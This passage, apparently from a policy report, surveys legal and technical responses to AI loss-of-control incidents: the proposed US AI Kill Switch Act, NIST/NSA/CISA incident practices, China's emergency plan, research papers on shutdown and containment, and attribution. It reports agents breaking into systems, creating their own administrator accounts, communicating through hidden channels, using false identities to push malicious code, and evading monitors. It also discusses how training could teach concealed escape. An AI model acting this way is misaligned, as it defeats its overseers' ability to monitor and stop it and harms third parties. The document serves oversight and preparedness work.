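On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or shut down their own models. If a "covered incident" occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

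Such incidents include a model that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitoring or pursues a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, so the secretary might begin by telling the developer to disable one capability. The developer would also have to preserve the weights and operating records, which would fill the gap in American law on evidence. Officials could inspect its premises to check compliance. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

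As Anadolu describes it, the bill would not seem to cover two of the models involved in the 2026 incidents. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, that the company offers to outside users and that bring in at least $500 million a year. The Medicare agent was an internal model, and so was one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

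Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would let a minister issue directions to operators of essential services, including large data centres, when a cyber threat endangers national security. As introduced, the bill applied this power to operators' computer systems generally and had no special provision for stopping an AI model.

The argument for a shutdown power is that delay makes the problem harder to contain. Each machine an agent enters can give it passwords for others, so an order that would work on the first morning may achieve little by the next day. The company may also hesitate, because stopping a popular model loses it money and customers. In July, however, an order would not have saved much time. OpenAI blocked the test on the day it linked the attack to its agents, and it had lost the previous weeks because it did not understand its own warnings.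 A shutdown power is most valuable when a developer knows about the danger and refuses to act. The duty to build working controls in advance could help in that case and also when a developer has not recognized the danger.

Critics doubt that the government would use the power well. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think-tank, told Reason that officials were very unlikely to solve a cyber intrusion on the spot this way, and far more likely to misuse the law or create new problems. He also fears that companies would do no more than the law requires. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, writes that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The bill does name a decision-maker and list the conditions for acting, but one of them, an agent pursuing goals that nobody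 intended, is very broad. Agents do this in many trivial ways, so a secretary who wanted to act against a company could probably find an example.

Much of the harm from an order would fall on the developer's customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the June order could interrupt service at companies that had built the models into their software, even if all their staff were American. The effects would be worse if a hospital or an electricity company depended on the model, and defenders might lose a tool they were using against the incident that prompted the order. The bill is meant to limit this disruption by allowing partial restrictions and requiring developers, in some cases, to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier model.

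The Fable case also shows why people worry that governments will use such orders to pressure developers for unrelated ends. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after contract negotiations failed. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The jailbreak may have been as serious as Sacks said, but outsiders could not tell whether the order was a punishment because the letter was secret and set no public standard.

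That seems a better argument for writing a careful statute than for having none. The administration switched off two models worldwide without a shutdown law, and the only known lawsuit ended before a judge ruled. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. A statute could require written reasons, an expiry date, a court hearing within days and the same test for every developer. It could not guarantee that the government would act in good faith, but it would give a company specific requirements to cite in court.

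### Stopping a foreign model within an hour

Suppose that at noon an agent run by an American developer starts shutting down hospital systems in Britain, France and Australia, and the three governments want it stopped by one o'clock.

A senior British minister could in theory make emergency regulations without waiting for the King, but lawyers would have to draft them first, and British officials cannot enforce them on servers in California. France could ask the European Commission for interim measures, but the Commission would have to find a prima facie infringement and adopt a formal decision, and even then it could only take the model off the European market. Australia could direct its hospitals to disconnect, which might protect them within the hour if they were ready for the order, but the agent would still be running and could try other targets. In all three countries, the threat of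 later fines or lost business would give the developer a reason to cooperate, but would not give an unwilling developer a reason to do so before one o'clock.

The developer is under US jurisdiction, so the other three governments would probably ask Washington for help. American officials would have to believe them, choose a law and write an order. In June, Anthropic took up to several hours to switch off its models after receiving the letter, and according to Sacks, officials had already discussed the problem with the company. The Kill Switch Act would give officials a clearer power, but the secretary would still have to consult two other officials, and the developer would have to act "as soon as practicable". If the developer were Chinese, the request would go to Beijing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China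 has included AI security in its national emergency plan. If the agent had copied itself to computers the developer did not control, even a developer that complied might be unable to stop it.

No legal order is likely to work within an hour. The governments' best chance would be to telephone somebody at the developer who can stop the model immediately and is willing to do so on a foreign official's word. A formal order would then help over the following days, by preventing the company from restarting the model too soon and requiring it to keep the logs.

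## What response plans exist, and what do they leave out?

A legal order is unlikely to stop an AI system within an hour, so much of the early response to a control incident depends on what companies and officials have already agreed to do. China added AI security to its National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The US practices are much more specific about how to stop an agent, but they end once the company has reported the incident. China has an established system for what the state does after a report, but seems to have published less about agents.

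### Preparing for an incident and detecting one

The US agencies had started work before the public heard of any incident. ExecutiveGov traces the practices to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and to a workshop that the standards institute NIST held in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for that workshop, quotes the plan's aim of limiting the damage to critical services if AI systems fail. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the practices the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments where developers test models.

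The incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA, the civilian cyber agency, singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. That description fits the internal models behind the Medicare breach and part of the Hugging Face attack.

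For the first stage, "prepare", NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points. A company should give each agent only the access its task needs, state the limits of the task clearly, and keep agents from communicating outside the intended channels. It should also build ways to stop agents quickly, write a policy for defined scenarios, run drills and give outsiders a way to report incidents. Before a training run or test begins, senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk. That last step could have helped OpenAI in June, when its on-call staff decided that suspicious scanning was no reason to stop a test.

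The second stage, "detect", covers the agent's reasoning and outputs as well as the computers and network it uses. Agents should have no access to the monitoring software or its logs. The agencies also suggest "canaries", decoys that an agent would touch only if it had left its permitted area. They recommend testing the monitors too, because an agent's output might contain an attack on them. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that a company should use several monitoring models, ideally from different families, so they can check one another.

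### Shutdown and evidence

The agencies want companies to decide in advance what will trigger a shutdown. The Vanguard USA lists unintended activity, a failed control, and a monitor that has stopped working or shows signs of tampering. Under the last trigger, a company would stop an agent even if nobody had seen it misbehave, because the company could no longer see what the agent was doing.

The company should automatically stop the affected run and, depending on severity, pause the training or testing of similar agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the clean-up that follows. The company cancels any credentials the agent obtained, rebuilds the compromised environments, and looks for hidden code or communication channels that could let the activity resume. It also investigates whether similar agents took part.

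This advice might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI's responders found the hijacked package store on 5 July, they patched it without realizing that the agents were using it to communicate. If they had searched for other agents and hidden channels, they would probably have found the message boards. But OpenAI would first have had to suspect that its own agents were responsible, because the practices apply only to control incidents and near-misses.

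For the investigation, the company should preserve the model's weights and any intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training). It should also keep the test environment, the network logs and records of the actions its controls rejected, since a blocked request may be the only sign of what an agent was attempting. The logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning. Humans should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by AI models from a different family. In the outside review of the July attack, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading.

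A company that follows this advice would keep much more data than US law seems to require. Lawyers warn in National Law Review that the advice may conflict with a company's own deletion schedules and with privacy rules, and that companies should resolve these conflicts before an incident. The agencies' advice also covers only what is necessary to investigate, and the company under investigation decides what is necessary.

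### Conditions for restarting

The "recover" stage is the most demanding of the five. Before restarting its agents, a company should rebuild from verified copies and fix or report every flaw the agent used. It should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. It should also test whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them. OpenAI's patch of 5 July would have faced a much harder test under this rule, because the company would have needed to know what the agents had done before it could replay their actions.

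Incidents during training need extra care, because a model in training learns from whatever its developer rewards or penalises. If the model got a good score by breaking out, training may have made it more likely to break out again. If the developer responds by penalising the model for writing about breaking out in its reasoning, the model may learn to break out without writing down its plans. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

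The company's leaders decide when to restart. The agencies recommend independent auditors but do not appear to give them a veto, and no public official has to agree. The practices call for a written record of the decision and the remaining risk. An executive eager to finish a model could still accept a large risk, but the record would make it hard to deny later having known about it.

### Telling affected parties, government and the public

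The advice on notifying affected parties is broader than the reporting laws. A company should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not the final target. In July, this would have included Hugging Face and the four other services on which OpenAI's agents used accounts. The company should also share timelines and transcripts with the affected party's responders. A transcript would have shown Services Australia that the flaw was real and what the agent had done with it.

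The advice on reporting to government is that a company should first make any reports the law requires, such as cyber incident reports to CISA. It should then voluntarily send AI-specific information about incidents and near-misses to the new AI centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without instruction and why, not just on the compromised system.

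Under the practices, companies should also give the public details "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. The practices do not appear to set a deadline in hours or days for any of the voluntary notices. A company that waited for more facts before speaking, as OpenAI did for 29 days, could argue that it was following the practices.

### China's emergency plan

China began by planning the state's response. According to Zhang and colleagues, its National Emergency Response Plan lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. In April 2025, two months after the plan came out, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should establish technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

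A place on this list connects AI to a system that officials have used for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

1. *Prevention and preparedness*: reduce the risk and prepare the response.
2. *Monitoring and early warning*: detect an emergency as soon as possible.
3. *Response and rescue*: contain it and limit the harm.
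4. *Recovery and reconstruction*: repair the damage and learn from what happened.

TC260, the committee that writes China's cyber-security standards, applied these phases to AI in its September 2025 guidelines for companies offering generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The levels probably follow the scale that Chinese emergency law generally uses: ordinary, relatively major, major and particularly major. The guidelines also recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

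A common scale is an advantage over the American practices, because officials and companies can use it to compare incidents. But TC260 took its ten categories from a 2023 standard for classifying cyber-security incidents. The categories include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, but it is less clear which one would cover an agent that sends a false tip to the police. Monitoring inputs and outputs also suits a chatbot better than an agent under test, which may have no users and can cause damage through a long series of ordinary-looking commands.

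Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparedness for AI emergencies underdeveloped, and note that its AI rules mainly concern harmful content and security. They propose that regulators require developers to adopt "frontier safety policies". In these policies, a developer commits in advance to specific precautions if tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. There is good reason to make the policies mandatory, because of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

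The proposal deals mainly with the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a fire-resistant building code rather than a fire escape. For an emergency already under way, they suggest that companies restrict access to the model, computing providers cut off the hardware it needs, and governments or independent organisations have vetted experts ready to help. These are suggestions to the Chinese government, not its own plan.

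China had a small test of its approach in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. Central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents and shut them down if they behaved abnormally. The authorities acted without waiting for a disaster, but they relied on warnings and restrictions from ordinary regulators, so the episode shows little about how the emergency plan would work.

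### The gaps that researchers found in 2024 and 2025

In the United States, researchers had been asking for a government plan for two years before the October guidance. Wasil, Smith and colleagues studied federal preparedness in 2024 by writing scenarios and asking how the government would detect and respond to each threat. In their loss-of-control scenario, an AI company lets a new model take over much of its research. Tests suggest that the model will soon be able to deceive the people overseeing it, but the company continues because it fears a less careful rival. Some worried employees don't know whom in government to tell.

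Wasil and colleagues observed that the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of how ready the country is for disasters, did not cover AI risks. They made ten recommendations, and the government has since acted on only some of them.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular government interviews with developers' employees | No regular programme known |
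| A hotline staffed by AI security experts | None known; centres at NIST and the NSA accept voluntary reports |
| Government auditors inside AI companies | Private reviewers only, at the companies' invitation |
| An AI emergency unit | The Super Intelligence Force exists, with no evident power to compel reports |
| Response plans with defined triggers | Voluntary practices for companies; no public trigger for the government |
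| Regular drills | CISA has held exercises with industry |
| A clear division of responsibility between agencies | Still unsettled; several agencies and the Force share the work |
| Fast international communication | A US–China channel announced but apparently not yet working |

The other two recommendations concerned expertise in government and the protection of model weights. CISA's two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined incident, mainly covered security incidents involving AI. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency used the second to test a draft playbook for working with companies.

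MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide, possibly in two parts. One would cover cyber-security incidents involving AI, and the other misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. More than 400 people took part in the May workshop behind this work. Participants warned that an agent's failures could unfold faster than people can react. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that they also doubted responders could contain an agent by isolating one computer, since the agent may have access to many connected services. Investigators may struggle to recreate an incident because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, which strengthens the case for keeping full logs.

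*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, examined what governments and developers had in place to detect, escalate and contain a loss of control. It defined loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain a general-purpose AI system, with potentially catastrophic results.

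On detection, they found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs would be best. Governments relied on developers to test and monitor their own models, with little independent checking, and a model might behave differently in tests than in use. The 2026 incidents support the concern about self-monitoring, since OpenAI did not notice at the time that its agents were breaking into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. But those agents misbehaved during tests and training, so the immediate problem was that nobody stopped them there.

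Somani and colleagues concluded that firewalls and malware detection were essential for containment but might not be enough, especially if an AI system had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that developers prepare fast and flexible containment measures and practise their escalation procedures. They also suggested that governments agree on a definition of loss of control, consider mandatory reporting, track computing resources, and protect employees who raise concerns.

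The October practices cover many of the developer measures on this list, including drills and prepared shutdowns. Most of the measures that only governments can take are still missing at the federal level.

### Affected parties and the lack of force

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the American guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Ariel Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga and has a commercial interest in the subject, since organisations that suffer break-ins are potential customers.

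His criticism is partly unfair, because the agencies do ask developers to notify affected parties and help their responders. But the agencies wrote the practices for organisations that run agents. Affected parties get no instructions and no right to the transcripts they are supposed to receive. A victim can use the recommended channel for outside reports only if it knows whose agent was involved, and Hugging Face didn't know. A companion guide could tell victims which records to save and which agency to call if they suspect an AI agent but can't identify the developer. The agency could then ask every large developer to search its logs.

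A more basic weakness is that no company has to follow any of the ten practices. Keeping the technical advice voluntary makes some sense, since the agencies expect new methods to change how companies carry it out, and a law could lock in an early version. That argument doesn't apply well to saving logs or telling the owner of a damaged system, which companies will need to do however the technology changes.

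The practices could still matter in court. The National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, so someone suing a developer after an incident could ask why it had ignored them. This would help only after the harm was done, and only if somebody sued. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill that would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours. The bill would cover some of the most important developers, but because they supply the Pentagon, not because of the risks their agents create.

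Another criticism is that each organisation will keep its own records in its own format. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* calls for near-miss reports that set out the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and what happened afterwards. A standard form would be fairly cheap and would let one country check whether another had seen the same behaviour, but companies would still need a reason to fill it in truthfully.

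### When an incident becomes an emergency

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The US agencies have not set one, and for now they let each organisation score severity itself. Two developers could therefore give the same break-in very different scores, and an official who received both reports would not know which to read first.

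The numerical thresholds in California's SB 53 and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act serve other purposes and are based on casualties or economic damage. Zhang and colleagues describe a catastrophe as dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with the most severe tier of China's disaster-relief plan. An agent could spread through hospital networks for hours before the harm reached any of these thresholds.

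Conventional cyber policy has a more useful precedent. In 2016, a US presidential directive defined a "significant cyber incident" as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety, so officials need not wait for the harm to occur. The directive provided for agencies to form a joint coordination group in response. A similar definition for AI agents could be based on whether the agents are still running, whether they still have access they should not have, and whether they can reach systems that people's lives depend on. Responders can often establish these facts within hours.

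On 20 July, OpenAI's agents still had administrator accounts they had created for themselves, so an official would have had reason to treat the incident as ongoing. The Medicare agent had finished its work weeks before anyone noticed, so that breach called for a prompt notice but hardly an emergency response. The threshold would mainly ensure that somebody had to make a decision. Officials would still need discretion to act below it, because early reports will often be wrong or incomplete.

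China's four severity levels come closest to such a system. Chinese emergency plans normally put a higher level of government in charge of a more severe event. But it is unclear whether a grade that a company assigns under the TC260 guidelines would by itself bring in the central government.

### Does Australia need a plan of its own?

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, of the charity Good Ancestors, argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that Australia should follow China. The government's National AI Plan puts AI incidents under the existing crisis framework, which assigns each type of hazard a lead minister and a national plan. The framework doesn't list AI as a hazard, and the closest one it lists is a cyber incident, for which the cyber security minister leads the response and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it.

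Grundy and Sadler think this would bring together the wrong people and give them the wrong instructions. The framework defines a cyber incident by damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that teaches someone to make a biological weapon causes no such damage. They say the same of a model that escapes its operator and copies itself, but this example is weaker, because a model that copies itself onto other people's computers has usually compromised them. Cyber responders would be the right people to clean up those computers, but they would be less able to judge whether the model might do it again.

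The Medicare breach moderately supports their proposal. Cyber procedures were enough to confirm and repair the flaw, and a separate AI plan would not have made anyone read OpenAI's email sooner. But Australia's AI Safety Institute, which could have helped interpret the agent's behaviour, heard of the breach late. A plan with a list of people to call would have been a simple remedy.

They also want the government to decide who can authorise pausing, rolling back or restricting a model, and what would happen to the services that depend on it. Developers and data centre operators would meet emergency officials before a crisis, and the government would review its critical infrastructure law so that it clearly covered large AI computing providers. Most of this could go into an annex to the existing cyber plan, which might be better than a separate document if having two plans would make officials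 lose time deciding which one applied. Australia would need foreign contacts in either case, because the developers most likely to be involved are overseas.

Grundy and Sadler call China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. That seems a little generous, since much of what China has published on AI emergencies is guidance for companies. But their main point about Australia doesn't depend on that claim.

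### One incident under both plans

Eurasia Review reports that agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's July test. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

Suppose a private company had run the test, the maintainer had accepted the code, and hospitals had then installed it in a routine update.

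An American company following the October practices would have clear instructions for the first hours. It would stop the run, pause similar agents, and save the weights, the logs and the messages the agent had sent under false names. It would then warn the maintainer. The practices also include notifying the hospitals. But the company and the maintainer might not know which hospitals had installed the update, so the company would probably have to announce the problem publicly. After that it would report to CISA if the law required it, and voluntarily to NIST and the NSA.

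The ten American practices do not specify which agency takes charge, who warns the hospitals, or when to bring the matter to the president. Officials would presumably use their normal cyber procedures, which would work reasonably well for the malicious code, since criminals and foreign states have also hidden code in software updates. Those procedures would be less help in deciding whether the agent was safe to run again, a decision the practices leave to the company.

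A Chinese company would first have to work out whether the TC260 guidelines applied, because they are for providers of AI services and this model was only being tested. If they did apply, the company would classify the incident, grade its severity and act to contain it. "AI-generated cyberattack" looks like the right category, although it does not seem to distinguish an agent acting on its own from a criminal using one. Once hospitals were disrupted, the general emergency system would give officials defined responsibilities and ways to mobilise people and equipment, so the Chinese state would have instructions to follow for longer than the American agencies would.

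The Chinese instructions appear to offer little guidance on handling the agent itself. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, the official documents call for swift action but have no equivalent of the American advice on pausing similar agents or testing the new controls before a restart. Neither plan is written for the maintainer, who could withdraw the code from the project faster than any agency.

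## What if the system cannot be switched off?

The American and Chinese response plans both assume that somebody can stop the AI system. No publicly known case has proved that assumption false. The Medicare agent had already finished when OpenAI found out about it, and OpenAI could still stop the Hugging Face test. All the evidence about a system that nobody can stop comes from analysis and crisis role-playing exercises.

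### Why there is no single switch

A large AI model runs on many computers, so turning off one server does not stop it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, thinks emergency shutdowns at several layers would help with some problems. But in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, she points out that some AI systems run on computers outside US jurisdiction, and that some could run with no human in charge. The British government gave similar reasons for rejecting Lord Clement-Jones's amendment to add a "kill switch" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, it said that Britain could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

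Developers have ways to stop their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's new procedure, in which a monitoring model reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be acting dangerously. Staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is encouraging, but the break-in is what prompted the procedure, so this doesn't show how well it would catch a different kind of incident.

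Anthropic has focused on whether its monitors notice sabotage. It tested them on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight attacks every time. A shutdown that depended on those monitors would often not have started. The figures come from a report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the monitors may have improved since.

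### Extremely costly or impossible

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a framework for the worst cases. It uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which covers only cases where nobody controls an AI system and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". This definition is much narrower than the UN panel's, which sets no minimum harm, and would probably exclude every incident of 2026.

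What a government should do depends on whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". If people can still regain control, even with terrible losses, they need a response plan. Otherwise, such a plan is useless by definition, and only work done beforehand can help. This work, which Gruetzemacher calls resilience, aims to change the conditions so that the same event would be extremely costly to reverse instead of impossible. An impossible case need not end in human extinction, but people would permanently lose control over their future.

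When stopping the system would cause major disruption, responders first contain it by cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to operate. They then remove it before turning anything back on, because a dormant copy on somebody's computer could otherwise restart the crisis.

Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it, from accidental loss of control, which no system intends. For example, many agents might compete for money or electricity faster than people can follow, or a society might depend on AI for so long that nobody remembers how to manage without it.

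Automatic cut-offs called "circuit breakers", like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, suit fast accidents because people can quickly reset them. If an adversary is behind the incident, the response should escalate deliberately, with a more senior official approving each step. Officials keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

| Class | Response to an adversarial system | Response to an accident |
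|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restrictions on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a human must approve |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Partial or full network shutdown, denial of computing power, coordination between countries | Emergency orders from regulators, separation of national networks, controls on computing power |
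| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and factories, despite catastrophic harm to the public | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders |

The Hugging Face attack would need only a Class 0 response, since OpenAI could end the test without outside help. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently.

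The proposed rule for choosing a class is that the containment should do about as much damage as the incident. The comparison is sensible, but it could mislead officials who count only the harm already done. By the time an AI system had caused as much harm as a national power cut would, a power cut might no longer stop it. Officials would do better to compare the damage from containment with the harm they expect if they do nothing, though their estimate of that harm would be mostly guesswork.

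### What resilience would involve

Some resilience measures would keep containment possible no matter how capable the system became. Robots could be designed to stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic permission built into the hardware. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown control that can't be overridden through a network. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a Washington think-tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Every country with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate for this to work.

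Other measures, such as emergency food supplies, stocks of medicine and backup power, would reduce the harm from the shutdown. A leader who knows the country can survive a week without its networks is more likely to order a shutdown in time. These preparations would also be useful in a war, a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack, which makes them easier to justify than anything else in the framework.

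Gruetzemacher thinks resilience is more politically feasible than a pause in AI development, and suggests that it might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. Deterrence is the weakest part of this argument, because it assumes that the system would weigh its chances much as a cautious government does. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to related RAND work, gives a better reason to build resilience. Defences that could stop a superintelligent system from doing harm would also protect against a person, a company or a rogue state using one to seize power.

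It is hard to know what to defend. Gruetzemacher wants experts to list every condition that must hold for control to remain recoverable, but admits that it is unclear which organisation could do this. The list would also have to anticipate methods that people may not have thought of. The framework leaves out detection, verification and international coordination. The first two omissions are serious because responders can't choose between a circuit breaker and escalation until they know whether the system is working against them.

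### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), finds that cutting a data centre's electricity is most useful in a middle range of cases, where a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify. Once a system has spread to thousands of unknown machines, officials can't stop it by disconnecting one building.

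Even in the middle range, Colgan and colleagues conclude, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut the power quickly and lawfully. Officials might struggle to find the agent's hardware, and the law is uncertain. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If the company refused to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be to go to court, and cutting grid power would be a weak fallback. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

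### Three drastic options

If an AI system had spread around the world, a government might consider much more destructive measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach. The paper assumes that the system poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity or to the US government, since nothing less could justify such measures.

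**Electromagnetic pulse.** Governments could set off nuclear explosions high above the Earth to try to destroy the equipment the system runs on. The explosions would produce electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. But buildings provide some shielding, and nobody can know how much damage the pulses would do without setting them off. Affecting the whole world would probably take hundreds of detonations.

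The explosions would cause enormous collateral damage. People would lose the electricity and communications they would need to fight whatever remained of the AI system. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that using them may not be a viable option. If officials knew where the system was, cutting the power to a data centre or a region would do far less harm, although Colgan and colleagues show that this is difficult too.

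**A global internet shutdown** would make it harder for the system to copy itself and coordinate its copies. It would not remove existing copies, and people would have to hunt for them without using the internet. It would also disrupt banks, emergency services, armed forces and industrial plants.

The United States also probably could not shut down the internet. It has few central points of failure, and much of it is in other countries. A capable AI system might find routes that ordinary users never need. Vermeer thinks some methods might temporarily shut down much of the internet, but that physically disconnecting all of it would be impossible in any useful amount of time. Gruetzemacher is a little more optimistic about partial shutdowns, which could disrupt the AI system even if some copies continued to spread.

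**Specialised software.** One idea is "digital vermin", programs that multiply and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Another is a "hunter-killer" AI that finds the system's copies and deletes them. Software would do less direct damage than the other two options. However, a hunter-killer restrained enough to be safe might lose to an unrestrained opponent, and removing its restraints could turn it into a second rogue system. The hunter-killer's main advantage would be lawful access to whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer considers software the most promising of the three options, but also highly speculative.

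The paper concludes that existing tools may not work against a system that has already spread worldwide. This makes prevention and agreements between countries before a crisis more important. If governments had already agreed on what each would shut down, local and national measures could replace much of the unilateral action the paper examines. The analysis is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, so it doesn't show that every response would fail.

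### Working out what is happening

Officials can choose among these measures only if they know they are dealing with an AI system. At first they may see stolen passwords, strange network traffic and machines that have stopped working, which could also come from a foreign attack, a crime or a fault. In the United States, a different organisation would normally take charge in each case.

| What officials think it is | Who would probably lead | First response | Danger if an AI agent is responsible |
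|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign attack | The White House, with the military and intelligence agencies | Identify the state, deter it and perhaps retaliate | Conflict with a country whose help is needed |
| Crime or terrorism | The FBI | Preserve evidence and find the people responsible | Time lost looking for a culprit who does not exist |
| Technical fault | The system's operator and its regulator | Repair the system and restart it | The agent regains its access |
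| AI agent acting uninstructed | The developer, with the cyber agency CISA | Stop the agent, find its copies and warn others | None from the diagnosis itself |

The opposite mistake can be just as harmful. If officials blamed an AI agent for an attack that a foreign government had ordered, they might share details of their defences with that government.

The use of AI and the apparent country of origin are not enough to establish who is behind an attack. *AI companies plot "the day after"*, an Axios report reposted by Ya Libnan in October 2026, describes thefts of data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The suspect is a hacker from China who allegedly used Chinese AI models. The case appears to be an ordinary crime by one person, but an investigator who saw only the traffic might reasonably have suspected the Chinese state or an AI agent acting on its own.

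Tracing the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents took nine days, even with two companies willing to compare evidence. If a system deleted its logs, or a developer refused to hand them over, an attack could be much harder to trace.

### Two simulated crises

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think-tank, built this uncertainty into an exercise at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. They then saw signs of foreign interference and infrastructure weaknesses, and hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

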